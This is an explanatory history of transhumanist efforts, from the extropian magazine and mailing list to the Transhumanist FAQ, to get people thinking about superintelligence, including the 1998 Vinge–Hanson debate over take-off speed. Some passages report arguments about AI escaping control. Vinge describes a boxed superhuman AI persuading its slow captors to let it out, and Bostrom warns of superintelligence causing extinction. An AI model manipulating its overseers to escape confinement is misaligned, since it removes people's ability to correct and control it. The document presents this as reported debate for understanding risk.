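# Transhumanist public education and scenario planning for advanced artificial intelligence

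## Transhumanists, the Singularity and scenario planning: the background

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. From the late 1980s, some transhumanists also tried to get the public and decision-makers to think about machines more intelligent than humans. They used a magazine, mailing lists, popular books, conferences, courses, election campaigns and written scenarios of the future. Governments and large companies now discuss the same subject. It is hard to establish how much of that attention is due to transhumanists, because the idea of superhuman machines is older than their movement and other people reached it independently.

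### The movement and its organisations

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for the belief that humanity can transcend itself. A movement formed much later, in California. Bostrom (2005) writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that the British-born philosopher Max More and his friend Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom, an insider who co-founded a later transhumanist association, credits More with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense.

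More's branch, extropianism, rested on principles such as "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order". It was mostly libertarian at first, though More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". A left-leaning branch, which calls itself technoprogressive, wants governments to regulate enhancement technology and share it fairly. Critics have since grouped transhumanism with several related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, arguing that they all share one ideology.

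The organisations in this history differ in how openly they used the transhumanist label.

| Founded | Organisation | Relation to transhumanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Foresight Institute, set up to prepare for nanotechnology | Shared members, did not take the label |
| 1992 | Extropy Institute | Called itself transhumanist |
| 1998 | World Transhumanist Association, later Humanity+ | Called itself transhumanist |
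| 2000 | Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Shared members, did not take the label |
| 2004 | Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) | Shared leaders with the World Transhumanist Association, preferred "technoprogressive" |
| 2008 | London Futurists, a discussion group | Shared members, open to all futurists |
| 2014 | Transhumanist Party, in the United States | Called itself transhumanist |

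The World Transhumanist Association and the Extropy Institute existed side by side for some years and drew on many of the same people. The anthropologist Abou Farman writes in *Transhumanism* (2022) that the Association emerged from the Institute's break-up, but this cannot be right, because Bostrom, writing in 2005, mentioned the Institute's current president.

Machine intelligence was part of the transhumanist programme from the beginning. According to Farman, the core transhumanist claim is that the mind is fundamentally information, which silicon can process as well as nerve tissue can. Anyone who accepts this has reason to care about artificial intelligence, because a machine might come to think better than a person. A person might also move into a machine by "uploading", which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer.

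Still, AI was one interest among many. In a 1997 statement of aims, the Extropy Institute listed it after longer life, better reasoning and leaving the planet. *EXTROPY ONLINE now open for reading* (More, 1998) listed AI and uploading first among the magazine's topics. The order of a list is weak evidence, but Bostrom also held that transhumanism did not depend on such radical technologies, because it could continue with drugs, genetic tests and prosthetics even if thinking machines never came.

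### Good's argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The classic reason for expecting very rapid progress to superintelligence comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes.

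In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

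The early steps of Good's argument are hard to fault because they follow almost directly from his definition, but the "explosion" does not. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by an amount *g*, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is *g* + *g*/2 + *g*/4 and so on, which never passes 2*g*, so the machines keep improving for ever without an explosion. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink in this way, and whether they shrink depends on engineering rather than on the definition. Good also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, one at double the price would probably be ultraintelligent. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

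Good worried about control before he wrote his most quoted paragraph. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) traces the explosion argument to a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the implications, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, later took up the same problem under the name Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence designed to be reliably good for people.

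As the filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, later writers tend to leave out Good's condition that the machine be docile, and Bostrom cut it from his own quotation. They also tend to skip Good's opening sentence, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction".

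### Vinge's Singularity

The paper that gave transhumanists their best-known word came from outside their organisations. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer. In March 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He described four routes to intelligence greater than human:

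- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Progress on every route but the biological one depended largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Because of this trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought amplifying human intelligence would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure of that.

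Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded". Once minds greater than human drive progress, people before the event cannot reliably predict what comes after it. As Vinge noted, the mathematician John von Neumann had used the same word decades earlier, but apparently only for ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Writers have never agreed on the word's meaning. The inventor Ray Kurzweil tied it to long-run growth curves, and More counted three separate meanings and preferred to speak of a "Surge", meaning fast and accelerating change without a sudden break. In the broad sense, a Singularity is an expected period of change driven by superhuman intelligence, and writers disagree about how sudden it would be. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI, is one way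 it might happen.

Vinge gave two reasons for doubting that anyone could stop or contain superhuman AI. First, every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that banned the work would only ensure that someone else did it first. Second, he thought confinement would fail. He compared it to being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would surely find "helpful advice" that led them to let you out. He counted human extinction among the possible results of superhuman AI. Writers now call this an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined.

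He also described what would happen if his thesis were wrong. Engineers would be unable to automate the complex design work that better hardware required, so hardware improvement would level off early in the new century, and no machine would ever "wake up". These predictions make the paper easier to check than its tone suggests, though its date range still has a few years left.

### Scenarios and forecasts

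Vinge's thesis makes it hard to prepare for the Singularity, because a detailed forecast is little use if nobody can predict events beyond it. Vinge (2005) answered this problem twelve years later in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, telling a computing conference not to "buy a single grand projection" but to work out a variety of credible scenarios. He treated the Singularity as one of four. In the others, computers fail catastrophically, software stagnates, or governments use computing to enforce the law everywhere. He admitted that such a set does not cover every possible surprise.

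Scenario planning means describing several plausible futures in order to test plans against them, without claiming to predict which will happen. A forecast states what will happen or how probable it is, so people can later check it. If a forecaster predicts an event for 2030 and it doesn't happen, the forecaster was wrong. A scenario that doesn't happen isn't that kind of mistake, which also makes it easier for its writer to escape correction.

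Scenario planning has military origins. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, told short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner reports in *The man who saw the future* (strategy+business) that Leo Rosten, who worked in film, suggested the name "scenarios". Kahn's American approach came to assign probabilities to outcomes, while a French school wrote about which futures were desirable. Planners at the oil company Shell instead wanted scenarios above all to be plausible, as Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) explain in *Living in the Futures*.

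Pierre Wack, who led much of this work at Shell, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Managers come to trust them, but they fail when the world changes, which is when managers need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for the American economy to grow by 2.1% the next year, but it shrank by 1.8%.

The best-known form of the method is a grid with two axes. The planner picks two important uncertainties, gives each two outcomes, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Wack described a grid that Shell's French company drew up around 1970. Its two uncertainties were the supply of natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, and whether France would keep rules that favoured its national oil companies.

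| | France keeps its oil rules | France liberalises |
|---|---|---|
| **Much natural gas** | Strong competition from gas, and Shell's market share stays restricted | Strong competition from gas, but Shell can compete freely for oil customers |
| **Little natural gas** | Weak competition from gas, but Shell's market share stays restricted | Weak competition from gas, and Shell can compete freely for oil customers |

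Wack judged that the grid did not help much. It combined uncertainties everyone already knew about, and its four stories led to simple strategies that contradicted one another. Shell did better when its planners looked for things that were already settled but had not yet shown their effects. For example, they studied Iran's oil reserves and concluded that the country would soon have reason to raise prices instead of pumping more. During 1972 and early 1973 they warned that oil could go from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13.

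According to Wilkinson and Kupers, two-axis grids were never central at Shell. Peter Schwartz, who ran the company's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted them at the consultancy Global Business Network. When Shell's planners offered three scenarios, managers were tempted to treat the middle one as a forecast, and from 1989 the planners usually offered two.

Not everyone concerned with AI wanted stories at all. The Singularity Institute described its interest as "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

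### Four tests of reach

Reach is evidence that people outside the group promoting an idea heard, repeated or acted on it. Four tests help measure it: audience size, the presence of outsiders, the response of experts and officials, and change in public opinion.

Audience size is the easiest measure to find and to misread. The World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries when Bostrom wrote in 2005. But membership figures miss part of the audience, because some of the people around the Extropy Institute's mailing list and conferences were, in his words, "not necessarily joiners". Adding up magazine readers, list subscribers and conference guests overcounts the audience, because one enthusiast may appear in all three totals.

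An audience that includes outsiders is better evidence that transhumanist ideas spread beyond the movement than a large audience of members. Vinge's 1993 paper had such an audience, as he gave it at a NASA-sponsored meeting. However, an invitation does not show that anyone in the room was persuaded, and it can be hard to say who is an outsider. Farman calls the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom set up at Oxford University, a transhumanist think tank. A researcher there who repeats a transhumanist idea is evidence of its spread only if the institute was instead an ordinary academic centre.

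Responses from experts and officials count for more, since these people can change policy, but they may listen without acting. The strategy+business article records that Shell's managers often seemed to ignore their planners' warnings, and most companies that write scenarios struggle to base decisions on them. Experts who agree with transhumanists were not necessarily influenced by them. Turing expected in 1951 that machines would take control at some stage, and Muehlhauser found related fears in an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler. An expert who voices the same concern today may have got it from a transhumanist, Turing, a novel or working with the machines.

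Public opinion is the broadest measure, but changes in it are the hardest to attribute to a cause. In 1987 Clem Sunter, an executive at the mining company Anglo American, published a book with two scenarios for South Africa: whites would either fight to keep apartheid or accept a multiracial society. The book became a bestseller, and strategy+business reports that it is credited with helping white South Africans to see the value of a peaceful transition. It may have helped, but sanctions, unrest and political negotiation were also putting pressure on its readers at the time, and its sales don't measure how much of the change it caused.

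## The Extropy Institute: a magazine, a mailing list and five conferences

### The magazine and the list

The first issue of *Extropy* was 50 photocopies, which Max More and Tom Morrow (the pen name of Tom Bell) gave to anyone who would take one. The print run later grew to about 4,000, according to *Extropy magazine* (More, 2001). The magazine had published seventeen issues by 1996 and then moved to the web. In *Re-crafting the extropian image*, More (2001) blamed the end of the print version on a lack of money. He could not pay writers and had almost nothing to spend on promotion, whereas the technology magazine *Wired* launched with advertisements on the sides of Los Angeles buses.

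The magazine covered machine intelligence early on, alongside other subjects. In the second issue, Max More reviewed *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec about machines that succeed humanity, according to Reboil's wiki entry *Extropy*. Neural's *Extropy n.2* lists the contents of a 1993 issue, which included an essay by Moravec and articles on electronic cash, molecular-scale computers and self-transformation.

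The audience is hard to count. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), an essay on the group by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, gave the magazine "several thousand" subscribers. He may have meant the print run, some of which went to distributors. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) reported that when a British journalist visited in early 1995, the institute had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people followed its mailing list. More recalled that paid membership peaked while the magazine was in print. By 2001 it had not returned to that level, although he thought far more people knew the ideas.

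The mailing list began in 1991 and became the extropians' main meeting place. James Hughes, a sociologist on the movement's left and a critic of its libertarians, estimated in *The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) that the main list and its regional and topical offshoots had attracted thousands of subscribers, most of whom had never met another extropian in person. Traffic varied widely. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, Wilson (1994) reported that 21 people posted 24 messages during a quiet spell in May and June 1994. The searchable archive announced in *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds 256,000 messages from 20 years, or about 35 a day.

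Hughes also reported a poll of list members from early 2002. More than 80% of respondents were men, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. Hughes wrote that some women had left because of the aggressive style of debate. Asked when the next breakthrough would "radically reshape the future of humanity", respondents gave an average year of 2017, while 21% expected no such single event. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll is only a rough guide to the list, but it suggests that the arguments about AI took place in a narrow group.

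### The 1998 argument over Vinge's Singularity

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes how he tried to fix this by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did so, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join in on the mailing list. I. J. Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian were invited but did not comment. The economists' absence was a loss, because much of the argument turned out to be about economic growth.

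Vinge reduced his position to two statements. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for "another few years", and once it existed, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Neither statement covers the speed of the change, which he argued for with an analogy that Hanson (1998) quoted in full in *Singularity*. Natural selection tests designs in the world, while people can test ideas in their heads and so adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Vinge expected computers to run such simulations faster still, and he thought the resulting speed-up would look almost vertical to humans.

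Nick Bostrom's contribution to the collected *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) separated three claims: that superintelligence will come, that progress will turn nearly vertical, and that nobody can predict what happens afterwards. He was fairly open to a fast change, and guessed that with enough computing hardware, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms might produce superintelligence within a few years. If the software proved very hard, the first superintelligences might be uploaded human minds, and if uploading was impossible too, the Singularity would come later. He thought molecular manufacturing alone would not cause it, because people would still need years to design complicated machines.

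Bostrom objected mainly to the claim that the world after the Singularity is unpredictable. If nothing about it can be known, there is no point in trying to make it go well. He thought people could predict a good deal by asking what values the builders would give a superintelligence, since it would be able to reshape the world to fit them. Its only goal might be as many park benches as possible, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine. He thought it would take "a serious mistake" to give it values the builders didn't intend. This leaves out the problem that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was meant to solve, which is that builders may not know how to give a machine the values they intend.

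Hanson disputed how fast the change would happen. He described a common picture in which an engineer repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, and the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. He gave no other numbers, but simple ones show why this picture leads to an explosion. If the first improvement takes a month and each later one takes 1/1.01 times as long as the one before, the times add up to 101 months, so the engineer makes infinitely many improvements in about eight and a half years. If each improvement is also 1% harder than the last, the two effects cancel. Every step then takes a month, and intelligence grows by about 13% a year without ever becoming infinite.

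Hanson thought that the task does get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and factory workers' productivity rises more slowly as they gain experience. Better tools had made chip engineers much more capable for decades, yet chips had kept improving at the same steady rate. He also argued that if thinking becomes cheaper once, the economy gets larger once but need not grow any faster afterwards. However, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) used long-run economic history to suggest that the world might enter a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half.

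More had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he questioned whether superintelligence would follow almost at once and whether it would change everything within days or weeks. A mind that merely ran faster would still have to wait for experiments. He pointed out that human researchers already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to raise it. Even a true superintelligence would need money, machines and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity gains became visible. More therefore expected his Surge, though he allowed that physical change could come faster if advanced robots and nanotechnology arrived first.

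Max More's point about human researchers is weaker than his point about institutions. Nobody can copy a good scientist a million times or edit a scientist's brain, but people might be able to do both with a program. He considered millions of fast minds working together and still expected only "impressively swift improvements". Even the cleverest machine would have to build things and persuade people, but that limits its effects on the world more than it limits its own improvement.

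Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that people could understand greater minds in general terms, and that he had come to find it more plausible over the years. He referred More back to the analogy on the question of speed, and added that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". He most feared a sudden take-off during an arms race in which two states were each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win permanently. He wrote that this "might be a real extinction event".

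He also offered signs to watch for. In one scenario, AI never reaches human level because the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed improvement, and large projects would keep failing. A Singularity was more likely if programmers turned to unpredictable, "biological" methods for their largest systems. Lasting unemployment caused by technology would be another sign that one was coming. The sign about programming methods has held up well, since developers now train large AI models instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule.

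Hanson objected to the analogy, which he took to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He gave two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on growth. The programmer Hal Finney replied on the list that computers might still be too weak, compared with all the human brains at work, to make a difference. Hanson answered that even if computing came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, output would double perhaps every two years, which would be extraordinary but far slower than Vinge's "month or two".

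Near the end, Vinge thought a very hard take-off was the most likely outcome. He thought the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge would not elaborate on his opinions about speed or defend them. The exchange settled little, but it separated the questions of when superintelligence will arrive, how fast change will follow, and whether people can understand that change. It was reprinted 15 years later in *The Transhumanist Reader* as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

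### From lectures to "actionable conclusions"

The same arguments recurred at the institute's conferences. The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* page has the programmes but misprints the date of the first conference. *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94* (Whitaker, 1994) gives the correct date.

| Conference | Date and place | Keynote speaker | Machine intelligence on the programme |
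|---|---|---|---|
| EXTRO-1 | 30 April–1 May 1994, Sunnyvale | Hans Moravec | Keynote, "The Age of Robots" |
| EXTRO-2 | 17–18 June 1995, Santa Monica | Marvin Minsky | Keynote on Freud as an AI theorist |
| EXTRO-3 | 9–10 August 1997, San Jose | Eric Drexler, nanotechnologist | Panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a Singularity |
| EXTRO-4 | 7–8 August 1999, Berkeley | Max More | Little, as the theme was biotechnology, though Vinge spoke |
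| EXTRO-5 | 15–17 June 2001, San Jose | Ray Kurzweil | Keynote on the Singularity and two panels on superintelligence |

For EXTRO-5, More wanted fewer lectures. In *EXTRO-5*, the announcement posted by Russell (2001), More promised sessions in which two or more speakers would work with the audience towards "useful, actionable conclusions". The aim was a bigger change than the format, since EXTRO-4 had already consisted largely of debates and panels. Non-members who booked early paid $350, which would have kept out most people who were only curious.

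One of the four themes was whether machine intelligence was a threat or an opportunity. The answer was partly decided in advance. In March, *EXTRO-5* (More, 2001) described the session on friendly superintelligence with the phrases "Can we constrain future AIs?" and "Why relinquishment cannot work". The second was a response to Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had called on researchers to give up some dangerous technologies. The Extropy Institute called the conference part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against opponents of technology.

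More's list of possible speakers for that session included ten people, among them Minsky, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland, and John McCarthy, another founder of AI research. Only two of the ten sat on the panel: Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute was a sponsor of the conference, and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist. Michael Korns and John Smart joined them. More had planned the session with leading outsiders in mind, but the panelists were mostly from the movement or close to it. His list included people he had not yet approached, so those absent had not necessarily refused. A second panel, with Sandberg, More, the software developer Marc Stiegler and the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss, discussed whether people could keep up with AI by merging with it.

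About 150 people took part, according to Reason's *Live from Extro-5*. Sandberg defined friendliness as behaviour that benefits humans and does not harm them, and the panel discussed how software design might ensure it. The article also explained the disagreement over take-off. In a hard take-off, one self-improving computer quickly surpasses human intelligence. In a soft take-off, superhuman intelligence grows out of many systems that people develop to enhance themselves, and fits into the existing world.

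The reporter for *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, sat on the final panel, so the magazine was not a detached observer. But the article explained the AI debate clearly, which few other press reports on the group did. It mentioned no agreed conclusion from the superintelligence session, only that the Singularity Institute had guidelines and "let's hope they've got it right". The concrete result of the weekend was the Progress Action Coalition, a new campaign group set up to defend technology against its critics.

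### What the press took from it

The best-known profile of the group was Ed Regis's "Meet the Extropians", published in *Wired* in October 1994. Hardly anyone outside the group knew who they were before it appeared, according to The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species*, and Hughes agreed that it made them much more visible. Giulio Prisco, later a prominent transhumanist, recalls in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that he joined the mailing list after reading it. Regis also described the extropian handshake. A list member confirmed in *Extropian handshake* (2001) that his description was largely correct, and called the handshake very silly.

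The introduction to McClellan's cover story for the *Observer* in March 1995 called the group a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". He wrote at length about invented names, frozen bodies, private ownership of the air and a member whose handshake ended in a leap cut short by the ceiling. He covered uploading, but hardly mentioned the possibility that machines would outthink people, and did not mention Vinge's warning. He noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) ran a version of the piece within a week. The reference guide *alt.culture* called the group a "mini-cult", a description that Troyan (1997) passed on to the mailing list in *Extropian cult listing*.

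Goertzel's essay was harsher about the politics but explained more about AI. He described Yudkowsky's plan for a "seed AI", a modest program that could make itself smarter by rewriting its own code. He also quoted Moravec saying that it did not matter what people do, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Both this remark and the handshake came from the extropians themselves, and journalists found such oddities easier to write about than a disagreement over growth rates. The coverage brought new people to the mailing list, where they could find the arguments, but most readers of the coverage would have learned little about superintelligence.

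Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and critic of the group, believed that many influential thinkers were coming to share its outlook. His examples included Minsky, the politician Newt Gingrich and the vaccine pioneer Jonas Salk, so he was using the word "extropianism" very loosely.

### Closure, and More's verdict

The institute closed in 2006. Its president, Natasha Vita-More, told members in the institute's *Next Steps* (2006) that the board had voted unanimously to shut down because it considered the mission "essentially completed". She described the mission as bringing great minds together to develop ideas about new technologies, longer life and the future. The letter did not mention AI. Vita-More placed her hopes for the future in the "proactionary principle", Max More's answer to the rule that new technologies should be proved safe before anyone uses them. Reason's *Extropy Institute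 Closes* praised the institute's groundwork but conceded that transhumanism was "hardly a household word".

In 2023 a writer on progress suggested that the extropians had disbanded "without directly accomplishing much". More disagreed in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, writing that people from the community had created Bitcoin and "developed AI and neural nets". Charles Stross had taken the ideas for his novel *Accelerando* from years of reading the list, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had taken part in it.

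Some of these claims are better supported than others. Nobody has established who created Bitcoin, although Finney was among its first users. Neural network research began decades before *Extropy*, and Minsky was famous for his work on AI long before he spoke at EXTRO-2. The claim about Bostrom and Yudkowsky is much stronger. Both commented on Vinge's Singularity in 1998, before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute and Bostrom founded his institute at Oxford. The list gave them an audience and early critics, though their presence on it does not show that they got their ideas there.

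## Humanity+, the IEET and the Transhumanist Party

### Making transhumanism respectable

Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted it to suit transhumanists of any political view and to develop a version of transhumanism that academics could respect. Critics had seen what Bostrom called "cultishness" in some earlier gatherings. He did not name the extropians, but the *Observer* had called them a cult three years before.

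The association was a loose network until 2001, when Bostrom met James Hughes and Mark Walker, a philosopher who edited its online journal. Hughes became secretary, and the association soon had a constitution, non-profit status and local groups in many countries. It had 3,000 members in 2005, about eight times the Extropy Institute's paid-up membership ten years earlier, although Bostrom did not say how many of the 3,000 paid dues. Volunteers did all the work. In 2004 libertarian and left-liberal members fought over the association's direction, and it emerged leaning to the centre-left.

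The World Transhumanist Association reached outsiders mainly through the internet, press interviews and a yearly conference called TransVision. George Dvorsky, a Canadian transhumanist who organised the 2004 conference, mentioned three of its speakers in an essay for Gizmodo (2022): the performance artist Stelarc, the wearable-computing inventor Steve Mann and the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey. None of the three was known for work on superintelligence, though other speakers may have been. In 2008 the association renamed itself Humanity+. It also had a popular magazine, *H+ Magazine*, whose first editor was R. U. Sirius, formerly of the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000*.

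The association had two founding documents, a short Declaration and a long *Transhumanist FAQ*. In the Declaration, the founders expected technology to overcome the limits of both human and artificial minds. They opposed bans on new technology, but warned that a disaster or war involving it could wipe out intelligent life. They also held that the well-being of artificial minds would matter if those minds could feel. Only the FAQ singled out superintelligence as a danger.

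### What readers of the FAQ learned about AI

Superintelligence was a late addition to the FAQ. In July 1998, Bostrom (1998) told his fellow contributors in *FAQ: General questions* that he had added questions on the Singularity, superintelligence and dangers to their draft list. Michael Nielsen had suggested the last two. More than fifty people commented on the drafts.

Bostrom (2003) gave the fullest answers in version 2.1. He distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. A "weak" superintelligence is a human-like mind that runs faster, such as an uploaded brain running on a computer at a thousand times normal speed. A "strong" one is also qualitatively smarter. Speeding up a dog's brain would never produce a human intellect, and there may likewise be kinds of intelligence that no human brain could reach at any speed.

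To show that this could happen fairly soon, Bostrom estimated the computing power of the brain. He multiplied about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each, by 100 signals per second, and by 10 computer instructions for each signal at each connection. The result is 10¹⁷ instructions per second. Hans Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, was a thousand times lower. The fastest computer then under construction, due in 2005, was expected to perform about 2 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which exceeded Moravec's figure. Reaching 10¹⁷ would take nine more doublings, or until about 2019 if computing power doubled every 18 months. The American supercomputer Summit reached that speed in 2018, if its arithmetic operations count as instructions.

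The hardware forecast was good, but Bostrom considered the software harder to predict. Researchers might copy the brain's learning rules and let a machine learn from experience as an infant does, use classical AI and genetic algorithms, or upload a person and improve the copy. Today's large AI models also learn from examples, but engineers built them without first working out how the brain learns.

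Bostrom attributed the idea of the Singularity to "some thinkers" and reported that transhumanists disagreed about its probability. He explained the intelligence explosion and repeated his 1998 distinction between sudden change and unpredictable change.

Bostrom answered questions about danger more bluntly, writing that existing AI systems and their near-term successors posed no threat to human existence, but that a superintelligence whose goals took no account of human welfare could cause extinction. This could happen even if nobody had designed it to be hostile. His warning went further than his 1998 comments, when he thought it would take a serious mistake to give such a machine the wrong values.

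He also worried that the first superintelligence might serve only one person, a small group or the company that commissioned it. He counted this as an existential risk too, because most of humanity would permanently lose the benefits of the future even if everyone survived. He thought it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of disaster from all existential risks, including nanotechnology, biological weapons and nuclear war, below 20%. The figure covered the period before people become posthuman, meaning far more capable than any present human. He did not calculate it, and he admitted that any such estimate was partly subjective.

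Bostrom rejected Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies. He argued that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and would put people who obeyed it at a disadvantage to those who did not. He preferred "differential technological development", which means trying to develop protective technologies before harmful ones. He considered superintelligence "especially worth promoting" and thought it should come before nanotechnology, because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology could not make superintelligence safer.

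This argument depends on whether hurrying makes superintelligence more dangerous. Suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 20% chance of destroying humanity, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 80%. But if rushing to build superintelligence doubles its risk to 40%, the chance falls to 60%, and it would be safer for nanotechnology to come first.

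Bostrom's advice on timing had a similar weakness. He wrote that AI would become a serious risk only when its abilities approached those of humans, and that "at that point" people should promote friendly AI. That is too late to start if safe design takes decades of research. His answer on superintelligence was better because he asked economists, military strategists, legislators and many others to think about the problem well in advance. He called this perhaps the most important task humanity would ever face.

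### How the text changed

Much of the material on danger must have been added after 1998, because Joy's article appeared in 2000 and Bostrom took his account of existential risk from a paper he published in 2002. Bostrom also used Yudkowsky's term "friendly AI". Yudkowsky helped edit version 2.0, according to Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?* page, which now carries version 3.0.

The 1998 draft answer, *FAQ: superintelligence* (Bostrom, 1998), explained that a superintelligence could be a single program, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry, and that it need not be conscious. In 2003 Bostrom kept almost the same definition but dropped the remark about consciousness from his answer. The remark was useful because a beginner could easily assume that a machine has to be conscious to be dangerous.

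Version 3.0 has the same questions about superintelligence, the Singularity and extinction. One answer describes the present as "more than ten years after" a 1992 book was published, so that passage dates from about 2003. The credits have changed more than the text. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that he had produced the original FAQ with major contributions from others, including Max More. Humanity+ lists six people whose work inspired the FAQ, with More second and Bostrom last, and names the Extropy Institute as a source for the first version.

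The FAQ also describes when transhumanists expect superintelligence. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that many but not all of them expected it by 2050. According to version 3.0, the "vast majority" expect both superintelligence and nanotechnology within a hundred years, and many expect them well within the first third of this century. Neither answer cites a survey. The 2002 poll of the extropians' mailing list did give percentages, but its question was about the next great breakthrough, which need not be AI.

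### The IEET and technoprogressive policy

Hughes and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2004 as a think tank. Its stated purpose, as quoted by Bostrom, was to "promote the ethical use of technology to expand human capacities". The institute appointed fellows, who did not have to call themselves transhumanists, and addressed academics and policymakers, while the association recruited members and campaigned.

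The association's journal also moved away from the transhumanist label. It began in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*, became the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2004, and is now the institute's *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. Dropping the label probably made it easier for outsiders to take part. It also makes the movement's reach harder to trace, because readers can pick up an idea there without knowing that transhumanists started the journal.

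Hughes told Gizmodo that technoprogressivism tries to promote "a social democratic vision of an enhanced future". Bostrom had already applied this approach to inequality in the 2003 FAQ. If only the rich could afford to enhance their intelligence, he preferred progressive taxes and publicly funded access to enhancement rather than a ban. Under a technoprogressive AI policy, governments would regulate risky systems and share the gains from automation. Hughes, for example, has argued for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he expects machines to replace many jobs.

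Extropians who trusted markets and spontaneous order would have rejected much of this programme. But it addresses Bostrom's second worry well, since a superintelligence that serves only its owners is the extreme case of unequal access. It does less to address his first worry, because taxes and public services can spread the benefits of a machine that people control, but they don't make an uncontrolled one safe.

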